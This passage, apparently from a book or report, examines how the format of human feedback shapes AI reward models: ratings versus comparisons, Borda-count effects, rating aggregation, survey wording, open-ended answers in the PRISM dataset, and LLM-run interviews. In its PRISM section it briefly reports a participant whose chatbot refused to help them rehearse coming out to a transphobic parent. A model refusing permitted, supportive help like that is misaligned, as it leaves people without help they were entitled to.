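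The format also affected model evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 replies, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human annotators then judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the replies | Gain over unselected replies, reward model trained on ratings | Gain over unselected replies, reward model trained on comparisons |
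|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that evaluation favours models trained in the same format. The results clearly support this when people compared replies, but the 0.7-point difference when people rated them could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the lead from training on comparisons disappeared when people rated replies. Even so, a developer who trained and tested with comparisons would have reported more than twice the improvement that ratings showed for the same replies.

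### Three raters and two replies

Suppose three people read the same two replies and score them from 1 to 10. Each would choose the reply they scored higher.

| Person | Reply X | Reply Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | X |
| Second | 6 | 5 | X |
| Third | 1 | 10 | Y |
| Mean | 4.33 | 6.67 | |

People chose X over Y by two to one, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the best-fitting reward for X is higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But Y's mean rating is 2.33 points higher than X's. A developer who collects choices will therefore train the model towards X, while one who averages ratings will train it towards Y, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

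Counting choices gives everyone equal weight, no matter how much they care, which works against small groups with a great deal at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is government aid for low-income students. But the few who need the grant may be unable to afford college if they don't learn about it.

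Suppose including the information reduces the benefit by one point for each of the 80 percent who are well off and increases it by 20 points for each of the other 20 percent. The average benefit then rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points. But 80 percent of annotators choose the reply without the information, so the reward model scores that reply higher by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39.

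Averaging ratings would protect these students if a point means the same thing to everyone, but it may not. The third person in the table might find X insulting and Y exactly right, or might simply give everything a 1 or a 10, and two scores aren't enough to tell which.

Researchers can adjust for different uses of the scale, but their choice of adjustment may change which reply wins. One method subtracts each person's average score from their ratings. All three people in the table average 5.5, so Y stays 2.33 points ahead. Another method also divides by the spread of each person's scores. Each person's preferred reply then gets the same positive score and the other reply the same negative score, so X wins again. Subtracting the average corrects for generous scoring but leaves any exaggeration in place. Dividing by the spread removes the exaggeration, but with only two replies it also removes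 all information about how strongly each person prefers one to the other.

More ratings from the same person help. If the third person usually gives scores between 4 and 7, the 1 and the 10 probably show that the difference matters a lot by that person's standards. But the ratings can't show whether it matters more to them than to the first two, who may care less about chatbots in general or may just be more reserved.

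People can also exaggerate on purpose. If the first two learned that the developer averages scores, they could give X a 10 and Y a 1, and X would win by 7 to 4. Once everyone does this, ratings contain little more information than choices do. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving more weight to minorities with intense preferences is not always an improvement.

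Graded comparisons, with answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", record some information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another without requiring a score for each. Lambert's book describes a preference margin loss, which uses these grades in training to push two rewards further apart when annotators expressed a stronger preference. But comparing one person's "much better" with another's is no easier than comparing their scores of 10.

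### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With only two replies, counting choices is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more replies, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons puts them in the same order as the Borda count. Under this voting rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. For pairwise data, this is equivalent to ordering replies by their average share of wins against the others.

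Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A developer collects every pairwise comparison from each annotator.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average. The best-fitting reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but 60 percent actually prefer A. A single score per reply cannot reproduce all three results, so the best fit is a compromise that ranks B first.

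The outcome depends on C, which hardly anyone would want the model to imitate. Without C among the candidates, A would score 0.41 above B. A reply that a language model happens to write can therefore change how the others rank. The ranking also leaves out any view that no reply expresses.

The 40 annotators get their favourite here because they rank A last. A Borda count tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable over those that a majority loves and the rest dislike, which may suit an assistant that has to serve everyone. But it measures dislike only by a reply's position in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each person's opinion of a reply enters the count as a percentile, the share of alternatives that the person likes less. If two students both rank the grant information first, one who would lose a college place without it has the same influence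 as one who finds it mildly interesting.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because the same set of choices can occur whichever option is better on average. If the third of the three raters had scored X at 5 and Y at 6, all three choices would have stayed the same, but the mean ratings would have favoured X by 5.67 to 5.33.

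The theory also implies that the order learned from comparisons matches the order of average benefit if individual judgments vary around each reply's average benefit independently and in the same way for every reply. This may reasonably describe annotators judging which of two summaries is clearer. It fails for the grant information because a particular group cares far more about one kind of reply than about the others.

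The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. In practice, annotators see a handful of replies per prompt, and the reward model generalises from one prompt to others. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average benefit. It is harder to tell how closely a commercial reward model follows the Borda count.

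Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward insincere voting. In the example, the 60 supporters of A could pretend to like B least. B would then lose to C 40 to 60, its average would fall to 40 percent, and A would win with 60 percent. Annotators would need to know a good deal about the other replies and annotators to do this deliberately.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects the judgment. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the replies accounted for 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness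 data, 77 percent when it learned only from the harmlessness data, and 53 percent when it learned from both. The method thus detected that the data combined two standards, without labels marking which standard applied. A developer could use it to find replies to review, but would still have to ask people why they disagreed and how much it mattered to them.

### Coarser scales and majority votes

Developers also lose information after people have answered, when they merge points on a scale or reduce several people's answers to one. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how these choices affect a trained model. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each read five replies to prompts related to gender. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each reply was toxic,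 emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies.

Rating each quality separately showed combinations that a single overall rating would not show. Among replies rated as emotionally aware, participants also rated 20.8 percent as toxic and 33.5 percent as stereotypically biased. Each reply had about three raters, and their scores differed in 85.3 percent of cases.

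The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways and used each version to train seven language models by direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies. The table gives the average change in toxicity from the untrained models. A more negative figure means a larger reduction.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
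| Every rating, five points | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Ratings merged into two points, neutral answers dropped | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each reply | −0.158 |
| First person's rating of each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Five-point data reduced toxicity by 22 percent more than two-point data. However, everyone had answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers made the coarser versions by merging those answers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of discarding information, not the effect of asking a yes-or-no question, which might have pushed people with neutral views to pick a side or encouraged some to say yes to everything. Removing the neutral answers also left fewer ratings to train on, which could explain part of the difference.

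Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. The amount of data differs too, since the full set has 5,475 toxicity ratings and a vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 replies. Averaging is a fairer comparison with voting because it also leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1, as if nobody had objected. The average is 2.33, which the researchers' method rounds to 2, so the objection still has some effect. The full data keeps the 5 as a separate rating. Three people using a five-point scale will often have no majority, as with ratings of 1, 2 and 4. If the researchers dropped such cases or settled them arbitrarily, that may have weakened the majority-vote data.

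Training only on unanimous replies did worst by far. This is the extreme form of a common quality check, in which developers discard items that annotators disagree about. The check removes careless answers, but on questions of value it also removes replies where a minority saw something others missed.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a signal worth keeping. Their results support this if the goal is less toxic output, at least for gender-related prompts and as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Lower toxicity does not establish that the models also represented people's views more faithfully. If two in three people find a joke harmless, a model that avoids it follows the minority view. A developer who wanted models to reflect the spread of opinion would have to compare their behaviour with that spread, which a toxicity score does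 not measure.

In the same study, the format and processing of the ratings affected the models' toxicity at least as much as the raters' gender did, though the comparison is rough. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The difference was 0.044 between models trained on five-point and two-point data, and 0.084 between models trained on every rating and those trained on a majority vote.

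### Changing the question that goes with the scale

Two developers can both ask for a choice between A and B and still ask different things. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple video game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Moving costs points, coins earn a few, and reaching the destination earns many. After learning the rules, participants watched pairs of short paths and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

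- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The last two questions can have different answers. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Similarly, a path in the game might collect coins while heading away from the destination.

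Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices towards the path that earned more points during the clip. The effect was small but statistically significant. Asking about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but that shift could have been due to chance. Reward models trained on answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal play more often than those trained on answers to the neutral question, provided the training formula made the matching assumption about how people choose.

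A follow-up with ten people per question added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly changed people's choices, but towards a different standard from the one the researchers intended.

The game has an advantage over studies of chatbot replies because everyone learned the same point values, so differences in what people wanted are unlikely to explain the shift. But the groups were tiny, and a path on a grid has far fewer qualities to weigh than a reply about grief or politics. The gap between answers to "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply would you rather receive?" could well be larger, but this experiment cannot show that.

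Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it norms they thought it should have. So when a developer asks annotators which reply they like, the annotators may already be answering a question about how the system should behave.

Asking people what they expect others to answer is another way to get more information from a choice or a ranking. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 answers from 1,152 online workers. Most of the answers pair a person's own vote with a prediction of how others would vote. Workers ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Some formats required a full ranking, others only the top one, two or three items.

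People's predictions of how others will answer can reveal when a minority is right. Suppose 65 percent of people say one country has the larger population and 35 percent name another. If people predicted on average that only 20 percent would name the second country, that answer is "surprisingly popular". Those who know the right answer often know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered, while those who make the mistake expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

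A method that also uses people's predictions of others' answers usually recovered the true order much better than votes alone. Hosseini and colleagues measured success with a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. When people ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, the correlation rose from 0.08 with an ordinary Borda count to 0.40 with the predictions. When they picked their top three of five items and predicted a full ranking, it rose from 0.02 to 0.70. But under one of the three voting rules tested, predictions slightly lowered accuracy when people gave only a top choice and a predicted top choice.

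Hosseini and colleagues suggest that such data could help train reward models. This seems promising for factual judgments, such as which reply contains an error. The reasoning fails for values, because there is no correct order for the minority to know. If 30 percent of annotators want a religious reply to a message about grief, and people expect only 10 percent to want one, the method would pick the religious reply for everyone. The gap shows that the preference is more common than people think, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to serve it, but it is no reason to impose that preference on the other 70 percent.

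## Open questions answered in writing

An open question lets people raise views that the designers never considered, but only if those views come to mind. Survey researchers describe the concerns that come to mind most readily as "salient". People tend to think about things that matter to them, so salient concerns are often important, but not always. Someone may care a great deal about an assistant getting facts right but not mention it because it seems too obvious. Someone else may bring up killer robots because of a film they saw last week.

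In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) ran an experiment to test whether open answers reflect respondents' important concerns, and found that on balance they do. This gives developers some reason to treat common answers as important, but people may also care about things they leave out.

People can also express mixed feelings in their own words. Chang and Ferguson found more complexity, ambivalence and negativity in Americans' open answers about international trade than other researchers had inferred from widely cited closed questions.

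### The wording still steers the answer

Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of this open question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). The table shows the first problem each person named.

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
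|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

The environment went from being almost never mentioned to being the most common answer. A telephone survey of 1,005 people two months later gave similar results for the first and last versions. In a third survey, changing only "important" to "serious" in the traditional question made little difference, so the shift must have come mainly from asking about the world, the future and what happens if nobody acts.

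These answers do not contradict each other, because the country's biggest problem today may not be the world's biggest problem in 30 years. But no single version of the question produces a full list of what people care about. Similarly, people asked what personality an assistant should have will probably ask for politeness, while people asked what AI might do to the world if nobody intervenes will mention fears about jobs or war.

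Smyth, Dillman and colleagues found in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys* that a larger answer box substantially improved the answers of people who responded late to a survey, but had little effect on early responders' answers. A short introduction that drew attention to the length and quality of answers improved both groups' answers.

### Who leaves the box empty

Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) examines 30 open questions from online surveys of American adults. The share of people who skipped a question ranged from 4 to 25 percent, with a median of 13 percent. The median was 12 percent for questions that asked for one word or a short sentence, and 17 percent for those that asked for several sentences. These figures count only empty boxes as skips, so someone who typed "??" is treated as having answered.

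People with less education skipped open questions more often, as did women, younger adults, and Black and Hispanic adults. Among those who answered, people with less education also wrote less. Answers averaged 74 characters (about 13 words) among people with a high school diploma or less, compared with 107 characters (about 19 words) among people with a postgraduate degree.

One possible reason is that some people find it hard to put their views into words. But the education gap was about as large for one-word questions as for longer ones, which suggests that writing ability is not the main cause. Geer's earlier article on political surveys, *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer it. Pew's largest gap fits this explanation. People who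 leaned towards neither party, who are probably less interested in politics, had a median skip rate of 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for supporters of either party. A view held only by people without a party would therefore appear in the answers about a fifth less often than an equally common view held only by party supporters.

People with complaints may also be more willing to write. *Open ended survey questions*, an article about surveys of university alumni, suggests this negativity bias as one explanation for why some groups respond more than others.

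Language is also a barrier for global projects. PRISM recruited people from 75 countries, but all of them had to write in English. Someone who can tell which of two English replies is better may still struggle to explain in written English when an assistant should stay neutral.

Adding a comment box can also reduce the number of answers to other questions. *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys* (Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues, 2021), a journal special issue, includes an experiment by Malte Luebker with 22,306 visitors to a German salary comparison site. Some saw a comment box beneath a closed question, some saw it on the next page, and others saw no box. For every 100 meaningful comments, the box beneath the question led about 370 people to skip the closed question and 10 to abandon the survey, while the box on the next page led about 20 to abandon the survey. Visitors who only want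 to compare salaries are probably less patient than paid annotators, but putting the box on its own page is an easy precaution.

### Asking for a random few explanations

*Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) describes a cheaper way to use open questions, which Howard Schuman proposed in 1966. The researcher asks people to explain a random selection of their closed answers. In Schuman's own survey, each respondent explained 10 of 200 answers. Because the selection was random, the explanations represented the whole sample, including people who would never have volunteered a comment.

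*Random Probes of GSS Questions* (Smith, 1988) describes a repeat of the exercise in the 1984 General Social Survey. Interviewers asked each person to explain one answer and collected about 55 to 65 explanations for each of 25 questions. A coder then tried to work out from each explanation which option the person had chosen. The coder was right 87 percent of the time, the same rate as in Schuman's study. The rate was above 95 percent for some questions but only 55 percent for the one that asked people how liberal or conservative they were.

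Some explanations made sense only alongside the closed answer. For example, one person was afraid to walk alone at night because the area was very quiet, while another gave the same reason for being unafraid.

The 87 percent figure is good evidence that most people understood the questions, but it doesn't show that the options included what they wanted. Someone has to read the explanations to find that out. An annotator who wanted a religious reply but had to choose between two secular ones could say so if asked why they chose the warmer one.

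The method would require little extra time from annotators. If an annotator made 200 comparisons at two and a half minutes each and explained 10 of them at 45 seconds each, the explanations would add seven and a half minutes to more than eight hours of work.

### The chance of catching a rare view

The formula for the probability that a candidate set contains a rare reply also gives the probability that a survey picks up a rare view. If a share *p* of people would mention a view when asked, the probability that at least one of *n* randomly chosen respondents mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

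With *p* at 1 percent and 300 respondents, the chance that nobody mentions the view is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the survey has about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. With only 50 respondents, roughly the number who explained each answer in Schuman's method, that chance falls to 39 percent.

However, *p* is the share of people who mention the view, which is smaller than the share who hold it if some people who hold it don't think of it when answering. If 1 percent of people hold a view and only a quarter of them would mention it, *p* is 0.25 percent. The table shows how this affects the chance of catching a view that 1 percent of people hold.

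| Share of holders who would mention it | Chance with 300 respondents | Chance with 1,500 respondents | Respondents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 99.9% | 598 |
| A quarter | 53% | 98% | 1,197 |
| A tenth | 26% | 78% | 2,995 |

It may not be too pessimistic to assume that only a tenth of the people who hold a view would mention it unprompted. In the survey about preparing children for life, people chose thinking for themselves from a list about 13 times as often as they mentioned it unprompted. If the same ratio applied to a view held by 1 percent of people, there would be only a 20 percent chance that any of 300 respondents would mention it. The list may have led some people to choose an answer they cared little about, so the true share who would mention a view they hold could be higher.

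The calculation also assumes that people who hold the view are as likely as anyone else to join the survey and write an answer. If they all speak a language the survey does not use, adding respondents will not reveal their view. Still, a larger sample usually helps reveal rare views when the question is open, but not when it is closed and its options leave them out.

A developer can learn from one mention that a view exists, but very little about how common it is. To find out, the developer can add the view as an option in a closed question and ask a new sample.

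### What 1,500 people asked for

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to imagine they were instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics, personality traits or features it should consistently have. They also invited participants to name unwanted behaviour and to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts. Everyone wrote an answer. The median length was 40 words, and a quarter of the answers had 26 words or fewer.

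In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers by the values they expressed. For each value, a researcher recorded whether the participant wanted it, rejected it, had mixed or unclear feelings, or did not mention it. The table shows some of the results.

| Value | Wanted | Mixed or unclear | Rejected | Wanted, share of all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
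| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| Being supportive, kind or caring | 348 | 8 | 6 | 23% |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 | 22% |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 | 21% |
| Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 | 9% |
| Enforcing norms and guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | 7% |
| Taking sides or influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 | 1% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or cite reputable sources, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some asked for facts even if unpopular or politically incorrect. An AI that follows expert consensus will sometimes disappoint people who want every view given equal weight.

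Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such different ideas of truth. Some of these ideas are compatible, however, since an AI can cite good sources for several sides of an argument. The answers also don't show how widespread the disagreement about truthfulness is, because the paper does not report how many people held each idea, and most participants who asked for truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate".

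People disagreed more clearly about human-likeness. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 57 percent wanted it, 33 percent rejected it and 10 percent had mixed or unclear views. Supporters asked for warmth, humour or natural conversation, and some wanted the AI to feign empathy even though they knew it had no feelings. Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships. But 85 percent of participants did not mention the subject, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate what the public wants.

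Open answers also contained reasons that a designer would be unlikely to anticipate. One participant objected to guardrails partly because a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A closed question about guardrails would probably not have distinguished this person from anyone else who wanted fewer restrictions.

Many participants attached conditions to their requests. One wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language unless the user expressly requested it. A single choice between two replies cannot record such a rule. A set of comparisons could, if only some prompts asked for a human-sounding reply and the replies to choose from included both kinds. The reward model would then have to infer from those choices a condition that the participant had stated in one sentence.

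The wording of the question encouraged some of these answers. It gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and many people drew the same distinction. Without that hint, fewer than 12 percent might have asked for customisation. The phrase "personality traits" may also have encouraged requests for politeness and friendliness, and the invitation to list unwanted behaviour probably contributed to the 265 objections to taking sides.

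Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also fact-checked 50 of the conversations PRISM participants had with chatbots. They found factual claims in 12, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate how people who sincerely want truthful answers may not reward them in comparisons, because they can't mark a reply down for an error they don't notice.

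They go further and suggest that developers' methods fail to identify what people want, since models still make things up despite a clear demand for accuracy. But developers may know that people want accuracy and not have managed to provide it. Learning what people want and training a model to do it are separate problems, and better questions can help only with the first.

### The same people's slider scores

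PRISM participants rated importance on sliders that measured agreement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Average scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89. So although only 49 percent of participants asked for truthfulness in their own words, most of the others probably wanted it too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make the same point about their results in general, and suggest that people may leave out features they take for granted.

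That explanation doesn't work for everything. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that 22 percent of people asked for politeness, given that chatbots are already polite.

People's tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes may have raised the slider scores, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because participants were much less enthusiastic about an AI that reflected their own values. That item scored 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides of the middle. When participants later explained why they had preferred particular replies, they rated "reflected my values or cultural perspective" 67 out of 100 for importance on average. The two figures come from different questions, and people could mark the second item as not applicable. Still, some people may have found it easier to judge whether shared values mattered once they had a conversation to think about.

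The sliders and the open question complement each other. The sliders show that nearly everyone wants factual replies, but three of the averages are too close together to show which attribute people would put first. Answers to the open question show that accuracy comes to mind most readily. They also reveal the disagreement about human-likeness, which was not among the eight attributes the sliders covered.

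After the sliders, participants could add their own attribute under "Other", and 332 (22 percent) did. Kirk and colleagues found that many of these comments repeated the attributes already covered, but others were about copyright, privacy, or support for people with dyslexia. Some participants asked for an AI that sounded human, while others asked for one that did not pretend to be human. The same disagreement appeared in the longer answers.

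This is a better result than survey researchers usually report for "Other" options, probably because participants could write something after answering every slider. In an ordinary closed question, a person who chooses "Other" has to give up the listed options.

### Coding the answers

Open answers can be counted only after a coder sorts them into categories. An open question then becomes much like a closed one, except that the coder, rather than the respondent, chooses the option.

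The simplest method is to count words. Kirk and colleagues listed the most frequent adjectives in the PRISM answers, and "human" came third, with 106 uses. One of their examples is from someone who wanted the AI not to pretend to be human, and a word count cannot separate that person from those who wanted the opposite.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers using a codebook, a list of defined categories. One researcher read all 1,500 answers and wrote codes for 400 of them before choosing an existing framework called ValueCompass, which draws on a psychological theory of basic human values. The researchers changed three of its codes and added two, human-likeness and seeking a relationship with the user, for common requests that did not fit. One of the study's main findings depends on the human-likeness code.

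The framework was an imperfect match in other ways. Nobody asked for 10 of its 51 values, including forgiveness and inner harmony. It also had no separate code for brevity, although other researchers found that length was associated with how PRISM participants rated replies. The coders put some requests for concise answers under "interpretability", along with requests for the AI to explain its methods or admit uncertainty.

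The way a codebook divides up values also affects which ones look popular. If the researchers had merged politeness with being supportive, kind or caring, the combined category would have covered at least 348 people, or 23 percent. If nobody had asked for both, it would have covered 679, or 45 percent, almost as many as truthfulness. Splitting truthfulness by what people meant by it would have produced several smaller values. The finding that people agree on little except truthfulness therefore depends partly on the codebook.

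Coders also disagreed about how to apply it. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and their agreement with the first coder was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if each coder found a value in 30 of 150 answers, an agreement of 0.49 would mean that they chose about 18 of the same answers and that each chose about 12 that the other did not. Some of the disagreement concerned support and kindness, the second most requested value, which makes the 23 percent figure for that value less certain.

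A language model agreed with the first coder about as much as the second coder did, scoring 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on all the answers. The first coder had seen the model's results before doing the full coding, which may have raised both figures. The model found values in more answers than the first coder did, but nine of their ten most common values were the same.

Drawing up the codebook was harder for a model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had one read the answers in sequence and maintain its own list of codes. The codes were useful at first, but as the model read more answers, they became too broad or repeated each other, and the model rarely corrected them. Newer work suggests that models can at least find relevant passages. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to pressure from users, three models marked passages covering 90 of the 97 that the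 author had marked in 40 transcripts, and they proposed additional codes. But the models did not reliably beat chance at predicting which codes people would apply consistently, so the author still needed human coders to decide which categories to keep.

Agreement can be much higher. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two researchers each drew up codes from the same 20 answers, then merged their lists and agreed on definitions. When they separately coded 30 new answers, their agreement on two questions was 0.87 and 0.89 on a similar scale. Adding a language model as a third coder lowered the figures only to 0.82 and 0.84. Thirty answers is a small sample, and the coders had written the definitions together, so outsiders might agree less. Still, the result supports Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's suggestion that developing their codebook jointly would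 have improved agreement.

Clearer definitions may also help people who did not write them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), online workers agreed with the researchers' coders 60 percent of the time when using the original codebook and 66 percent when using a clearer one. Only 10 workers used the first and 12 used the second, so the difference could be due to chance.

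High agreement between coders does not prove that they understood what people meant. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports that three language models gave identical codes to 58.9 percent of students' written answers. The researchers point out that this measures how consistent the models are with each other, not whether a person would agree with them. Adding a human coder may not expose every error either, because a person and a program can agree on the wrong code. In the special issue edited by Neuert and colleagues, Zhoushanyue He and Matthias Schonlau found that human coders and statistical learning programs had difficulty with the same answers.

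Rare views are especially easy to miss. In PRISM, five of the 1,500 participants wanted an AI that followed tradition. A random sample of 300 participants would have missed all five about a third of the time. The researchers could count the five because the framework they borrowed happened to include a code for tradition. It had no code for copyright, which participants raised under "Other". If a view has no code, a coder has to leave it out or force it into the nearest category, just as a respondent does with a list that lacks the right option.

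With written answers, however, the original words are still available after coding. Hale, who had helped to create PRISM, returned to the answers with Sepúlveda Coelho more than two years after participants wrote them, and anyone who doubts their categories can code the text again. For some purposes, a developer can also skip coding. The PRISM question asked people to write instructions for an AI, so a developer could give each person's answer, including any conditions, to that person's own assistant. When one assistant has to serve everyone, the developer needs to code the answers or combine them in some other way.

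## Interviews conducted by language models

Nobody asked PRISM participants what they meant when they wrote that they wanted a "factual" assistant, as an interviewer could have. Interviewing thousands of people one by one is slow and expensive, but language models can now conduct those interviews.

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, describe a simple design, which they released as open-source software:

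1. Researchers write instructions for the model. These set the topic, the opening question, a rough limit on the number of questions and some rules of style, such as never suggesting possible answers.
2. The respondent answers the opening question, which is the same for everyone.
3. A program sends the model the instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. This step repeats after every answer.
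4. When the model has covered the outline, or the respondent wants to stop, it writes a short code instead of a question. The program recognises the code and closes the chat.
5. A separate run of a model reads the transcript and summarises it or sorts it into categories.

Other designs stop after a fixed time or a fixed number of follow-ups. Some also use the transcript to predict how the person would answer new questions.

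Follow-up questions make answers fuller but harder to compare. Suppose two people want an assistant to stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming, and both begin by saying "neutral". If the model asks only one of them about exceptions, they will appear to hold different views in the transcripts.

### GATE: predicting a person's decisions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether interviews by a language model capture what people want. The approach is called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 questioned each participant for five minutes in one of three ways. With some participants, it made up examples for them to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. With others, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed reading about health and wellness. With the rest, it asked open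 questions, such as what hobbies they had and what drew them to those hobbies.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: choosing online articles to read, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of talking to GPT-4. In the article task, other comparison groups labelled real articles.

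Afterwards, the participants judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's transcript or paragraph and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. An estimate of 80 percent scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers compared this score with the one GPT-4 got without any information about the person. They also recalculated the improvement for every minute of the conversation, so a method that raised the score quickly rated higher than one that reached the same score later.

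The conversations generally led to better predictions than the participants' own paragraphs did, in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score and in 7 of 10 when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every task, although in the bread task the difference could have been due to chance. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task.

This supports closed questions less than it seems to, because participants could type any reply. One participant, asked whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child, said yes because a child was in need, a reason that a form with two buttons would not have recorded.

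The paragraphs did worst in the email task, where predictions were slightly less accurate with them than with no information. The decline may be noise, but some people also misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Seeing a concrete example reminded this person of a case their rule had left out.

Participants rated how mentally demanding the exercise was from 1 to 7. They generally found talking to the model easier than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. The accuracy of the conversations therefore did not come from extra effort by participants.

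The scoring rewards only information that helps with the test cases, which the researchers wrote or collected themselves. If a participant's view about stealing bread depended on something none of the test cases mentioned, an interviewer that discovered it would get no credit.

### OPEN: choosing the most informative question

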